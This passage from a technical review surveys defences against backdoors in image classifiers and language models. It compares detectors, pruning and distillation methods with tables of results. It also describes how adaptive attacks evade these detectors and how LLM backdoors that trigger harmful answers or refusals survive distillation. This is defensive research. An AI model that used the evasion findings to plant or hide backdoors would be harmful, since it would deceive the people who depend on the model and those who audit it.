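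The researchers then tested backdoors whose trigger works only on images from a particular class. The network must use both the original content and the trigger, and the triggered examples overlapped with clean members of the target class in a projection onto two principal components. At a setting that detected 95% of the target classes, activation clustering now wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean classes on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.15% and 0% for SCAn. Knowing how features normally vary within a class evidently helped SCAn find a second group that simple clustering missed.

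SCAn needs few clean images. A set equal to 0.3% of the training data was enough in one test, and the method still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. But its comparison between classes works only if most classes are clean. If an attacker poisons half the classes or more, a high J becomes normal and the target classes no longer stand out.

### Low variance in the pixels

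*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) uses the opposite signal, low variance. If a trigger always has the same appearance and position, the pixels it covers hardly vary across poisoned images. The defence looks for such pixels and needs no clean images.

The defence begins with very small networks of one or two convolutional layers. These networks can learn a simple trigger but perform poorly on ordinary images. For each label, the defence selects the 20 correctly classified images about which the network is most confident, since these are the most likely to be poisoned. It then finds the pixel that most influences the prediction in these images. If that pixel's influence is distributed differently in the images with the lowest confidence, the defence flags the label as suspect.

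The defence then reconstructs the trigger. It keeps the pixels that have a strong influence and vary little across the 20 images, and takes their average colours as the pattern. It pastes this pattern onto images from other classes, and discards the pattern unless the network assigns enough of those images to the suspect label. For each remaining pattern, it trains a detector to flag poisoned images throughout the dataset. Finally, it trains a clean model. Unlike the covariance methods, this defence also gives the defender a picture of the trigger.

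Aseervatham and colleagues compared their defence with SCAn, ABL and AGPD at a poisoning rate of 10%. They ran each of 80 experiments on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet five times. ABL identifies poisoned examples by how quickly the network fits them, and AGPD, like SCAn, requires some clean images. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned images found with the share of flagged images that are poisoned. "Blended" triggers are partly transparent.

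| Trigger and target | Pixel variance | SCAn | ABL | AGPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, one target class | 99.2% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| Blended, one target class | 93.9% | 90.1% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Opaque, every class a target | 80.1% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 59.4% |
| Blended, every class a target | 45.3% | 0.2% | 26.7% | 52.6% |
| All experiments | 78.7% | 55.4% | 62.5% | 70.8% |

SCAn was nearly as good as the new defence when there was one target class, and slightly better on CIFAR-10 with opaque triggers. Its overall average is low because it failed almost completely when every class was a target. This failure is expected because SCAn compares classes with the median class.

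The pixel-variance defence can miss faint triggers. A trigger with opacity a leaves (1 − a)² of a pixel's original variance, so an opaque trigger removes all of it, one with 50% opacity removes 75%, and one with 10% opacity removes only 19%. A variance estimate from 20 images is typically off by about a third if the pixel values are roughly Gaussian, so it can't reliably reveal a 19% drop. On Tiny ImageNet with every class a target, the F1 score fell from 66.5% for opaque triggers to 42.6% at 50% opacity and zero at 10%. But low variance is not the only clue, and with one target class on CIFAR-10, the score at 10% opacity was still 93.3%.

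These experiments used only fixed triggers and heavy poisoning. In the single-target tests on Tiny ImageNet, about 10,000 triggered images shared a label with 450 clean ones, so 96% of the class was poisoned. The results therefore provide little evidence about classes in which only a few per cent of the images are poisoned.

### When triggered and clean features overlap

The covariance methods assume that triggered examples differ from clean members of the target class in the network's features. Training does not guarantee this, since the network only has to assign both groups the same label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, each with 100 poisoned images. The defence was given the class to examine and flagged 135 images in each test. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned. At best, the defence found almost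 half of the poisoned images, while random selection would have found about 17 of the 100.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of separation for ten attacks on four image datasets. One measure is the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups form distinct clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or 150 images.

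| Attack | ASR | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.355 |
| Blend | 94.8% | 0.276 |
| Adap-Blend | 87.9% | 0.149 |
| Adap-Patch | 92.2% | 0.050 |
| Narcissus | 98.9% | −0.007 |

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch are designed to reduce separation, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack. All three attacks worked, so a strong backdoor does not require a distinct cluster of poisoned training examples. Separation also depends on the dataset. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the ordinary Blend attack had a silhouette score of 0.473 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.022 on the larger images of Imagenette, where its ASR was 98.9%.

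Another method might separate the groups even when the silhouette score is low. Tajalli and colleagues calculated the score after compressing the features into a two-dimensional map, which may lose the direction that distinguishes the groups. A second measure, based on differences along the most informative directions, was only 25% lower for Narcissus than for BadNets. However, it covers triggered test images rather than the poisoned training images used for the silhouette score. Narcissus and the two adaptive attacks use stronger triggers at test time, so someone searching the training set has only the fainter versions to detect.

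Some low scores reflect failed backdoors. With 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch had an attack success rate of only 30.1%, so its low silhouette score of 0.254 is weak evidence of an effective hidden attack. The ranking of attacks by separation also depends on the network. The rank correlation was 0.73 between two convolutional networks, but only 0.35 between ResNet-18 and a vision transformer.

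Tajalli and colleagues also compared their measurements with the results of ten defences. Feature-based detectors tended to do better where the features separated more clearly, but no single measure predicted the success of all the defences. No single attack left the smallest traces in all three of the places they could appear, which were the input images, the features and the model's weights. An attack that evades a covariance test may therefore still be detectable in the images or the weights.

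### Choosing the layer

Poisoned examples may also overlap with clean ones because the defender has chosen the wrong layer. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, compared triggered images with clean members of the target class at every layer. The difference was usually greatest in the second half of the network but before the final feature layer, which many defences use. This is plausibly because clean images begin to resemble the target class at an earlier layer than triggered ones do, but both groups have similar features by the last layer because the network must give them the same label.

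Their defence screens new inputs to a finished model and does not clean the training set. Using a small set of clean images, it calculates the mean feature vector of each class in the later layers. It then finds the layer where the clean images' average cosine similarity to their class mean rises most. For each new input, it adds up the input's cosine similarities to the predicted class's mean in that layer and the two before it. It flags the input if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average.

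The table gives averages over six attacks. The first percentage in each cell is the share of triggered inputs detected, and the second is the share of clean inputs flagged by mistake.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise analysis | 98.1% / 1.3% | 100% / 5.9% |
| Activation clustering | 96.9% / 31.8% | 24.7% / 12.3% |
| SCAn | 79.9% / 1.6% | 45.6% / 6.6% |

SCAn performed much worse on GTSRB in the experiments of Jebreel and colleagues than in those of Tang and colleagues. The two groups used different attacks, and Tang and colleagues used a small convolutional network and counted detected classes, while Jebreel and colleagues used MobileNetV2 and counted individual inputs. On CIFAR-10, SCAn detected at least 84% of triggered inputs under five of the attacks but only 0.02% under a clean-label attack.

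A false-alarm rate of 5.9% may be high for everyday use. On GTSRB, if one input in a hundred contained the trigger, the layer-wise method would catch all the triggered inputs, but about 85% of the inputs it flagged would be clean.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li report in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)* that other detectors also improve when they use the selected layer. They also tested an attacker who tries to make triggered and clean features similar in every layer. The backdoor remained effective and detection fell only slightly, but the model's clean accuracy dropped enough that, in their judgement, a user would reject it. This is encouraging for the layer-wise approach, but the adaptive attacks measured by Tajalli and colleagues reduced separation with almost no loss of accuracy. With 0.3% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the Adap-Patch model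 had a clean accuracy of 94.5%, against 94.7% for the clean model. Tajalli and colleagues measured separation in the layer just before the output, so an earlier layer might have exposed the poisoned images.

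## Detecting a backdoored model without its poisoned data

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has a few hundred clean inputs, but no training set and no triggered examples. They can compare the features of clean inputs with the statistics the model stored during training, or disturb the network and see which predictions it defaults to. Both approaches work well in published tests, but they are harder to use when the model's training history is unknown, because ordinary differences in training can look like a backdoor.

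### Comparing stored statistics with clean inputs

The batch-normalisation statistics stored in a backdoored model come from a mixture of clean and triggered examples, while the defender's inputs are all clean. Zheng and colleagues use this mismatch to score each channel, which they call a neuron.

They assume that a neuron's values over the training set follow a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, one for clean examples and one for triggered examples, weighted by the poisoning rate. In the neurons that carry the backdoor, the two means are far apart. In all other neurons, the two distributions nearly coincide, so the stored statistics match those of clean data.

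The score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two Gaussians it is

KL = ½ ln(V/s²) + (s² + (m − M)²)/(2V) − ½

where m and s² are the mean and variance on the defender's clean inputs, and M and V are the stored mean and variance. The score is zero when the two pairs agree.

In the earlier worked example, 5% of the training examples carried the trigger, which raised the neuron's value by 4. The neuron's stored mean and variance are 0.2 and 1.742, but on clean inputs they are 0 and 1. The score is 0.2775 + 0.2985 − 0.5, or about 0.076, and roughly 85% of it comes from the difference in variance. The score doesn't depend on the layer's arbitrary scale, because multiplying all the neuron's values by a constant changes the stored and measured statistics together.

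The score depends strongly on the poisoning rate. For the same neuron, it would be 0.18 at a rate of 10% but only 0.006 at 1%. A clean neuron also scores about 1/n on average by chance, where n is the number of independent values the defender has. With 500 values, that average is 0.002, so the score at a 1% poisoning rate would be less than three times the chance average. Detection is somewhat easier in convolutional networks than this suggests, because each image supplies a grid of values per channel.

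### The entropy score and the pruning step

Zheng and colleagues also propose a score for defenders who do have the poisoned training set but can't tell which examples are poisoned. It uses differential entropy, −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx, which measures how spread out a probability density p is. The method rescales each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that only the shape of their distribution affects the entropy. Among distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, which is 1.42 after this rescaling. The neuron in the worked example has an entropy of about 1.31.

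Both methods end by pruning suspicious neurons, which means setting their weights to zero. The first prunes neurons whose KL score is more than u standard deviations above their layer's average, and the second prunes those whose entropy is more than u standard deviations below their layer's average. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Tiny ImageNet.

This rule works only if backdoor neurons are rare. If a share p of a layer's neurons have the same high score and the rest score zero, each high score lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the average. This distance exceeds 3 only when p is below 10%, and 4 only when p is below about 6%, so the rule would miss a backdoor spread evenly over a fifth of a layer.

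The experiments on CIFAR-10 used ResNet-18 networks, seven attacks, a poisoning rate of 10% and 500 clean images. The table gives averages over the attacks. One of the comparison methods, from *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021), removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy | Running time |
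|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 94.3% | |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 40.8% | 92.5% | 12.4 s |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 20.7% | 92.6% | 25.7 s |
| Entropy pruning | 2.5% | 93.8% | 10.7 s |
| Batch-statistics pruning | 3.2% | 93.9% | 0.4 s |

The batch-statistics method worked with only ten clean images against three of the attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the ASR to below 2% for six of the seven attacks. The exception was Refool, whose trigger resembles a reflection in a window and whose ASR fell only from 80.6% to 23.8%. On CIFAR-10, defending against Refool also required more clean images than the other attacks did. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Refool's clean and triggered distributions lie closer together.

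These results are strong, but they were obtained at a poisoning rate of 10%, which suits the method. Other pruning defences do badly at very low rates. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) reports that Wu and Wang's method reduced clean accuracy to 14.4% on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor and a poisoning rate of 0.05%. The paper's own method left clean accuracy at 56.3%, or 77.3% after fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that backdoor neurons are better hidden among the benign ones when poisoning is light. The KL score probably has the same weakness, since it shrinks so quickly as the poisoning rate falls.

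The main experiments also cover only backdoored models, so they don't measure how often a clean model contains neurons that exceed the threshold. They show only that the scores identify the right neurons once somebody suspects a backdoor.

### Mismatches in clean models

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, found a sizeable mismatch in models with no backdoor. They were studying a way to adapt a network to new data by recomputing its batch-normalisation statistics. Doing this on ordinary test images should have made almost no difference, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.8% to 60.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

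The cause was data augmentation, the random changes that developers make to training images so that a network generalises better. Only the training images had been randomly shifted, with black padding at the edges. In one example, this padding produced a separate peak in the values of a filter in the first normalisation layer, and the peak vanished on the unshifted image. When Burns and Steinhardt applied the training augmentation while recomputing the statistics, accuracy returned to 94.8% and 64.0%.

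That filter's statistics are much like a backdoor neuron's. Some training images contain a pattern that the defender's images lack, and the pattern adds a second group of values. Both of Zheng and colleagues' scores could therefore flag the filter. Comparing each neuron with the others in its layer helps if a shift affects the whole layer, but not if it affects only a few filters. A defender who knows the augmentation can reproduce it, but many downloaded models come without that information.

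The mix of classes also matters. When Burns and Steinhardt recomputed the statistics on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from a single class, accuracy on those images fell below 50%. Accuracy stayed high when they left the last 16 of the 37 normalisation layers unchanged. Deep layers are therefore the most sensitive to an unbalanced set of clean inputs, and they are also where triggered and clean inputs tend to differ most. Blur, noise and other changes in image quality also cause mismatches, which is why *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) recommends re-estimating the statistics.

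The method needs stored statistics for comparison, so it doesn't work on models without them, including most transformers. A close match also doesn't prove that a model is safe, because whoever supplies the file controls the stored values.

### Disturbing the weights

Wu and Wang observed that backdoored networks tend to predict the target class on clean inputs when their neurons are adversarially perturbed. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds a detector on this observation, which needs neither stored statistics nor an estimate of normal variance.

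BAN multiplies each neuron's weights and offset by factors close to 1 (0.7 to 1.3 on CIFAR-10), chosen to increase the network's errors on clean images as much as possible. In a clean model the errors spread over many classes, whereas in a backdoored model many of the errors are predictions of the target class.

The result varied from one search to the next, so Xu and colleagues added a second step. They fit a mask that gives each feature just before the final layer a number between 0 and 1. The mask is trained so that the features it keeps classify clean images well and the leftover features classify them badly, with a penalty to keep the mask small. BAN then passes only the leftover features of the disturbed network to the final layer, and flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one class. In a small four-layer network with a BadNets backdoor, 3,607 of 5,000 clean images went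 to the target class, compared with 419 in the clean version.

The main test used 20 clean models and 100 backdoored ones for each of three architectures. Neural Cleanse, an older detector, searches for the smallest pixel change that makes the model assign all images to a given class, and flags a class if that change is unusually small. The next three detectors in the table look for triggers in the features as well.

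| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (of 300) | Clean models flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 158 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 211 | 10 |
| Unicorn | 243 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF, improved version | 260 | 9 |
| BAN | 290 | 0 |

The comparison depends partly on tuning. With default settings, FeatureRE failed even on BadNets and Unicorn flagged every model, so Xu and colleagues changed both methods' settings. BAN's own result is still impressive. It also flagged 18 of 20 models with a clean-label backdoor and detected backdoors in a Swin transformer, which the batch-statistics method could not examine.

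### Why BadNets can be faint on clean inputs

The feature-based detectors had surprising trouble with BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the attacks. The original version of BTI-DBF, which also fits a mask to the features, flagged only 5 of 20 ResNet-18 models with a BadNets backdoor, but all 20 with a backdoor from Bpp, an attack whose trigger subtly reduces the number of colours in an image. Xu and colleagues conclude that the BadNets backdoor is "not prominent in the feature space".

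Their evidence is the classification loss on the leftover features. In a BadNets model, the loss on clean images was almost as low with these features (0.26) as with the masked ones (0.21). For Bpp and two other recent attacks, WaNet and IAD, the loss with the leftover features was between 2.25 and 2.80.

Part of that contrast may come from the size of the mask. For WaNet and IAD, the mask kept at least 90% of the features, so the remainder may have been too small to support any prediction. A ten-class model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and only the loss for Bpp is clearly higher.

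Prominence also depends on the poisoning rate, which was 5% for these BadNets models. In a separate series, the leftover loss rose from 0.17 at a 1% rate to 2.06 at 10% and 4.27 at 50%, although the attack already worked 98.7% of the time at 1%.

This result is compatible with the measurements of Tajalli and colleagues, in which BadNets separated triggered from clean training images more clearly than four other attacks did, because Xu and colleagues fit their mask to clean images only. A backdoor that is conspicuous when the trigger is present can evidently be faint without it. Defenders who have only clean inputs therefore have reason to doubt that every backdoor raises feature variance by the reported 30%.

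### Adding noise to the features

*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) adds Gaussian noise of strength σ directly to the features after every activation function, runs the same input up to 1,000 times and counts how often the network predicts each class.

For a ReLU network, they prove that the features at each layer have the form σv + e. The vector v depends on the noise and the weights but not on the input, and e stays below a fixed limit however large σ becomes. As σ grows, the input therefore has less influence on the predicted class. The predictions settle into a distribution that depends only on the model, so in principle the defender needs almost no clean data.

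The proof doesn't show which class dominates that distribution. In the experiments, clean models spread their predictions over many classes, while backdoored models predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs. This held for five attacks and three combinations of architecture and dataset. Noise in the input pixels could also push predictions towards one class, but generally not the target class.

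The effect was weaker in networks with fewer layers and in DeiT, a vision transformer. As the noise increased, backdoored DeiT models first concentrated on the target class and then partly spread out again, so a defender who tested only at high noise might miss the backdoor. Ren and colleagues present APEX as a way to study networks and give no detection threshold or error rates, so its performance as a detector is unknown.

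### How ordinary training differences mislead a detector

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how a developer's choice of learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step, can cause false alarms. The method examines the weights of fine-tuned language models without running the suspect model, but its problem with scale applies equally to features.

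Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted fine-tuned model from those of the suspect model and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. A token that belongs to a trigger should score high. The raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 between their rankings of the tokens. The method therefore expresses each token's score in standard deviations from that token's average over pairs of clean models. It flags the suspect model if its highest score exceeds the highest score from any held-out clean model.

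With this threshold, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which scored 5% and 6% above it. Both had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. They were probably flagged because their weights had moved less than normal, so their difference from the trusted model did not resemble a difference between two ordinary fine-tuned models. Khilar then rescaled every model's weight changes to a typical size before comparing them. After this change, no clean model exceeded the threshold, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in the test. The score of one backdoored model, trained at twice the usual rate, fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

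Six clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and the experiments used small language models and one artificial task. Even so, they show that a threshold based on models from one training recipe may not apply to another. Raw feature variance is even more sensitive to differences in scale than a score that already uses clean models as a reference.

Training choices can also hide a real backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) notes that training may change the usual test models more than a working backdoor requires, which makes them easier to detect. It recommends also testing detectors on backdoored models trained with fewer poisoned examples and a lower learning rate. In Khilar's study, an attacker who trained against the token score prevented the method from identifying the trigger in both cases tested, and the backdoor still worked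 every time.

### Detectors and quantised models

Many models run in quantised form, with weights stored in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32 to save memory and time. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five standard defences before and after quantisation on two ResNet-18 models with a BadNets backdoor, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB.

| Precision | Detections (of 10) | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, GTSRB |
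|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 8-bit | 0 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 4-bit | 1 | 91.0% | 99.3% |

All three detections came from Neural Cleanse. The other four defences, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, failed even at full precision. According to the published procedure, each defence received only clean data. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned examples within a dataset, and the data contained none for them to find. The study therefore shows the effect of quantisation on only one of the five defences.

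Neural Cleanse failed to detect the backdoor. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the change needed to reach the target class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1 over all classes. On the 8-bit model, the size was 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye attribute the identical sizes to flat regions and jumps that quantisation creates in the loss, which leave the search for a trigger without a useful direction.

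A simpler explanation is that Neural Cleanse's search had no gradient to follow, because PyTorch's quantised layers don't support the gradient calculations it needs. The experiment used PyTorch's dynamic quantisation, which by default converts the fully connected layers of a network like this one and leaves the convolutions unchanged. In a ResNet-18 that affects only the final layer, which would explain why clean accuracy and ASR didn't change. If this explanation is right, the backdoor was no better hidden than before, and the features just before the final layer were the same.

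The 4-bit results come from a simulation that rounds the weights throughout the network. On CIFAR-10, this reduced clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%, and Neural Cleanse failed. On GTSRB, accuracy hardly changed and Neural Cleanse still worked. Other forms of quantisation often merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights, which would remove the stored statistics that Zheng and colleagues rely on. Pandey and Ye's advice to test a model before quantising it is sound either way, but it doesn't help a defender who receives only the quantised version.

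### Screening many models

A real difference between backdoored and clean models can still make a poor test when backdoors are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in a hundred has a backdoor and that feature variance among clean models follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 15% of its mean. Among backdoored models, it is also Gaussian with the same standard deviation, but its mean is 30% higher.

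A defender who accepts false alarms on 5% of clean models would set the threshold about 25% above the clean average. About 64% of backdoored models exceed it. If 100 of 10,000 models are backdoored, the test flags 64 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 clean models, so only about 11% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

| Standard deviation among clean models | False-alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged (of 100) | Clean models flagged (of 9,900) | Flagged models with a backdoor |
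|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 64 | 495 | 11% |
| 15% | 0.1% | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 5% | 0.1% | nearly 100 | 10 | 91% |

A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct but misses most of the backdoors. Reducing the spread among clean models helps far more. Defenders could do this by comparing a suspect model only with models of the same architecture and training recipe, if they can find or train enough of them.

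The same arithmetic applies to better detectors. BAN flagged none of 60 clean models in its main test, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of almost 5% would get the same result about one time in twenty. With that false-alarm rate and 97% of backdoors detected, only about one flagged model in six would have a backdoor. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

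## Removing backdoors by changing feature statistics

Several methods for repairing backdoored models change the statistics of the model's features, so their results also test the 30% claim. If raised variance helps a backdoor to work, lowering the variance should weaken the backdoor more than other changes that disturb the model equally. RobustKD, the distillation method built on the claim, lowers variance directly. ETF-FT instead imposes a symmetric final layer, and activation correction moves the features of triggered inputs back towards their normal distribution, which can raise their variance.

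### How RobustKD alters the teacher

Chen and colleagues assume that the defender has a suspect teacher and some clean images, but no access to the teacher's training. RobustKD changes the teacher's features before the student copies them:

F′ = F + mp

Here F stands for the features of one layer, p is a "mask" of the same size, and m is a number that sets the mask's strength. Each layer used in distillation has its own mask, which starts as the layer's average features over several clean images. Training then adjusts the masks to reduce the sum of two losses. The variance loss is Var(F′) at the last distillation layer. The classification loss, meant to preserve accuracy, is low when the teacher's final layer receives F′ and gives the correct label a high probability. Finally, the student learns to reproduce the altered features.

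The two losses have equal weight, so their balance depends on the arbitrary scale of the layer's features. Doubling the feature values would quadruple the variance loss.

The masks' starting values suggest that each mask is the same for every input. If so, the mask on the last layer can lower the within-example variance but cannot change the across-input or within-class variance, because adding a constant to a feature moves all its values equally. In the invented network B, the first image had the features 10, 8, 4 and 2, with a within-example variance of 10. Adding a mask of −3, −3, 3 and 3 gives 7, 5, 7 and 5, with a variance of 1. The mask has the same effect on the other three images.

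The response to a trigger also stays the same. If a trigger adds 8 to the fourth feature, it still adds 8 after the mask. A fixed mask on the last layer can therefore greatly reduce the measured variance while leaving the backdoor's signal intact. Masks on earlier layers can affect that signal if the altered features pass through the rest of the teacher, because a shift can push a neuron below zero, where a ReLU sets its output to zero.

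### Results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues tested RobustKD against the CKD and latent backdoor attacks and compared it with ordinary feature distillation. Their teachers and students were mostly wide residual networks (WRN) and PyramidNets. The table shows student results under the CKD attack.

| Dataset | Teacher and student | ASR, ordinary | ASR, RobustKD | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RobustKD |
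|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WRN 28-4, WRN 16-2 | 90.17% | 4.32% | 78.23% | 74.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet-200, WRN 28-4 | 95.68% | 10.54% | 83.47% | 81.42% |
| GTSRB | PyramidNet-200, WRN 28-4 | 94.87% | 6.73% | 100.00% | 97.51% |
| Flower-17 | PyramidNet-200, WRN 28-4 | 75.81% | 6.42% | 90.45% | 86.74% |
| ImageNet | PyramidNet-200, WRN 28-4 | 53.34% | 6.93% | 84.26% | 81.64% |

Across both attacks and all twelve combinations of dataset and networks in the main results, RobustKD lowered the average ASR from 78.0% to 5.8% and the average accuracy from 89.7% to 87.2%. The paper states that RobustKD always reduced the ASR to below 10%, but one student in the table had a higher ASR. Two other students, whose structure was closer to the teacher's, kept ASRs of 10.94% and 13.32%.

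RobustKD lowered the ASR by more than 85 percentage points, which is too much to be chance. For the first pair of networks in the table, the paper gives two different ASRs after ordinary distillation, 96.14% and 90.17%, which suggests that repeated runs differ by several points.

However, ordinary distillation is a weak comparison because it is not designed to remove backdoors. The abstract mentions four baselines, but the results include no student repaired by fine-tuning or any other defence. The results show that RobustKD removes these two backdoors, but not whether a simpler method would also have removed them.

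The published algorithm also relies on information that a defender would lack. In each round, it measures the student's accuracy and ASR to find the mask strength that gives the highest accuracy and the lowest ASR. Measuring ASR requires the trigger, but the paper's threat model gives the defender only clean images. This may have little effect on the main results, since those experiments used a fixed strength of 0.2. A real defender would still have to choose the strength and the stopping point from clean accuracy, which does not show whether a backdoor remains.

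### Whether lower variance explains the results

Chen and colleagues also trained the masks with each loss on its own. The classification loss alone worked well, leaving only 2% of the backdoor in the best case. The variance loss alone removed more of the backdoor, but it usually reduced accuracy by about 6%, and by 8% at worst. With both losses, accuracy was about as high as with the classification loss alone, but the backdoor was somewhat stronger than with the variance loss alone.

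The classification loss succeeded without a variance term, which counts against the causal reading. If anything, this loss favours larger features, because they make correct predictions more confident. Lowering variance is therefore probably not necessary for removing these backdoors, although the paper doesn't report the variance that each loss produced.

The extra effect of the variance loss is some evidence that lowering variance helps remove backdoors. But accuracy also fell, and a change that damages a teacher's ordinary features will often damage its backdoor too. A fair test would compare the two losses at equal accuracy.

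RobustKD worked reliably only when it altered every distillation layer. When it altered only the last one, between about 20% and 69% of the backdoor remained in the student. Altering the last two still left at least 40% in one test with CKD.

This pattern fits the algebra of a fixed mask, which can level the last layer's features but cannot cancel their response to a trigger. A simpler explanation is that the student kept copying unaltered features from the earlier layers. On either explanation, treating only the layer where the variance loss is calculated was not enough.

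A stronger mask weakened the defence. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger masks make the features larger and so raise their variance again. That could be right, but they don't report the variance for any mask strength. They could test the explanation directly by plotting the student's ASR against the variance achieved, using experiments they have already run.

### A teacher trained to have low variance

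The most informative experiment uses a CKD teacher that Chen and colleagues trained with a penalty on feature variance. This teacher still had an ASR of 90.56%. They used RobustKD to distil four students from it and measured each student's ASR. For comparison, the table includes the same kinds of student distilled with RobustKD from ordinary CKD teachers.

| Student | Ordinary CKD teacher | Low-variance CKD teacher |
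|---|---|---|
| WRN 16-4 | 13.32% | 16.14% |
| WRN 28-2 | 10.94% | 19.43% |
| WRN 16-2 | 4.32% | 14.42% |
| ResNet 56 | 3.31% | 12.86% |

RobustKD reduced the ASR to between 13% and 19%, even though these backdoored teachers had little excess variance to remove. This suggests that it does not work mainly by removing excess variance. Variance may still play some part, because the students kept 3 to 10 points more of the backdoor than students of the ordinary teachers did.

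Two missing measurements limit this argument. The paper does not report how much the penalty reduced the teacher's variance. If the variance hardly fell, the experiment was just another test of ordinary CKD. The paper also gives no result for ordinary distillation from the low-variance teacher, so we cannot tell whether RobustKD removed the backdoor or whether this version of the backdoor already transferred poorly to students.

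### Backdoors that distillation loses anyway

Many backdoors don't transfer to a student model even without a defence. Chen and colleagues saw this with a third attack, which uses a hidden trigger. Its ASR after ordinary distillation was 6% to 24%, so they left it out of the RobustKD tests.

The same happens in language models. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2 using Alpaca, a popular set of instructions. The backdoors made the teachers answer harmful requests, with ASRs from 10.3% to 93.3%. Every student had an ASR below 6%, and in three of the six, harmful answers were no more common with the trigger than without it. The trigger words appeared in only about 1% of the instructions or not at all, so the students had almost no chance to learn how their teachers reacted to them. However, a backdoor that De Muri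 and colleagues designed to survive distillation reached an ASR of about 60% in some students.

Whether a backdoor survives distillation also depends on what the student copies. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used a backdoor of this more durable kind, which makes a model refuse requests. Some students trained on the teacher's written answers to general instructions, and others learned to match its output probabilities on the same kind of data. With the trigger present, students trained on answers refused 1.1% of requests on average, close to the 0.8% refused by models that had not been distilled. Students that matched probabilities refused 57.5% on average and up to 85.5%. The probabilities evidently carry traces of the backdoor that rarely appear in the teacher's written answers. Features may carry even more, in which case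 a backdoor would transfer relatively easily through feature distillation, the setting of RobustKD.

The training prompts also matter. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, put the trigger in 2% of the prompts. The students' average attack success rates were between 53.3% and 61.7% with three conventional distillation methods, and 89.2% with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them.

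A low ASR in a student is therefore good evidence for a defence only if ordinary distillation on the same data would have preserved the backdoor. RobustKD's main results include a comparison with ordinary distillation, but its low-variance experiment does not.

### Fixing a symmetric final layer

ETF-FT, a cleansing method by Gu, Javidi and colleagues, starts from the simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF), the symmetric arrangement of final-layer weights that neural collapse produces. With C classes, the weight vectors have equal lengths and the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1). For example, with three classes the vectors lie 120 degrees apart in a plane.

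Backdoors tended to distort this symmetry, so ETF-FT imposes it. The method replaces the final layer's weights with a randomly generated ETF, freezes them, and fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean data. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

The table compares ETF-FT with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy. TrojanNN is an attack that modifies a pretrained model, and ViT is a vision transformer.

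| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | ETF-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNets | 95.1% / 89.0% | 10.0% / 91.6% | 2.9% / 91.8% |
| ResNet-18 | TrojanNN | 99.9% / 91.2% | 3.1% / 91.9% | 0.0% / 92.4% |
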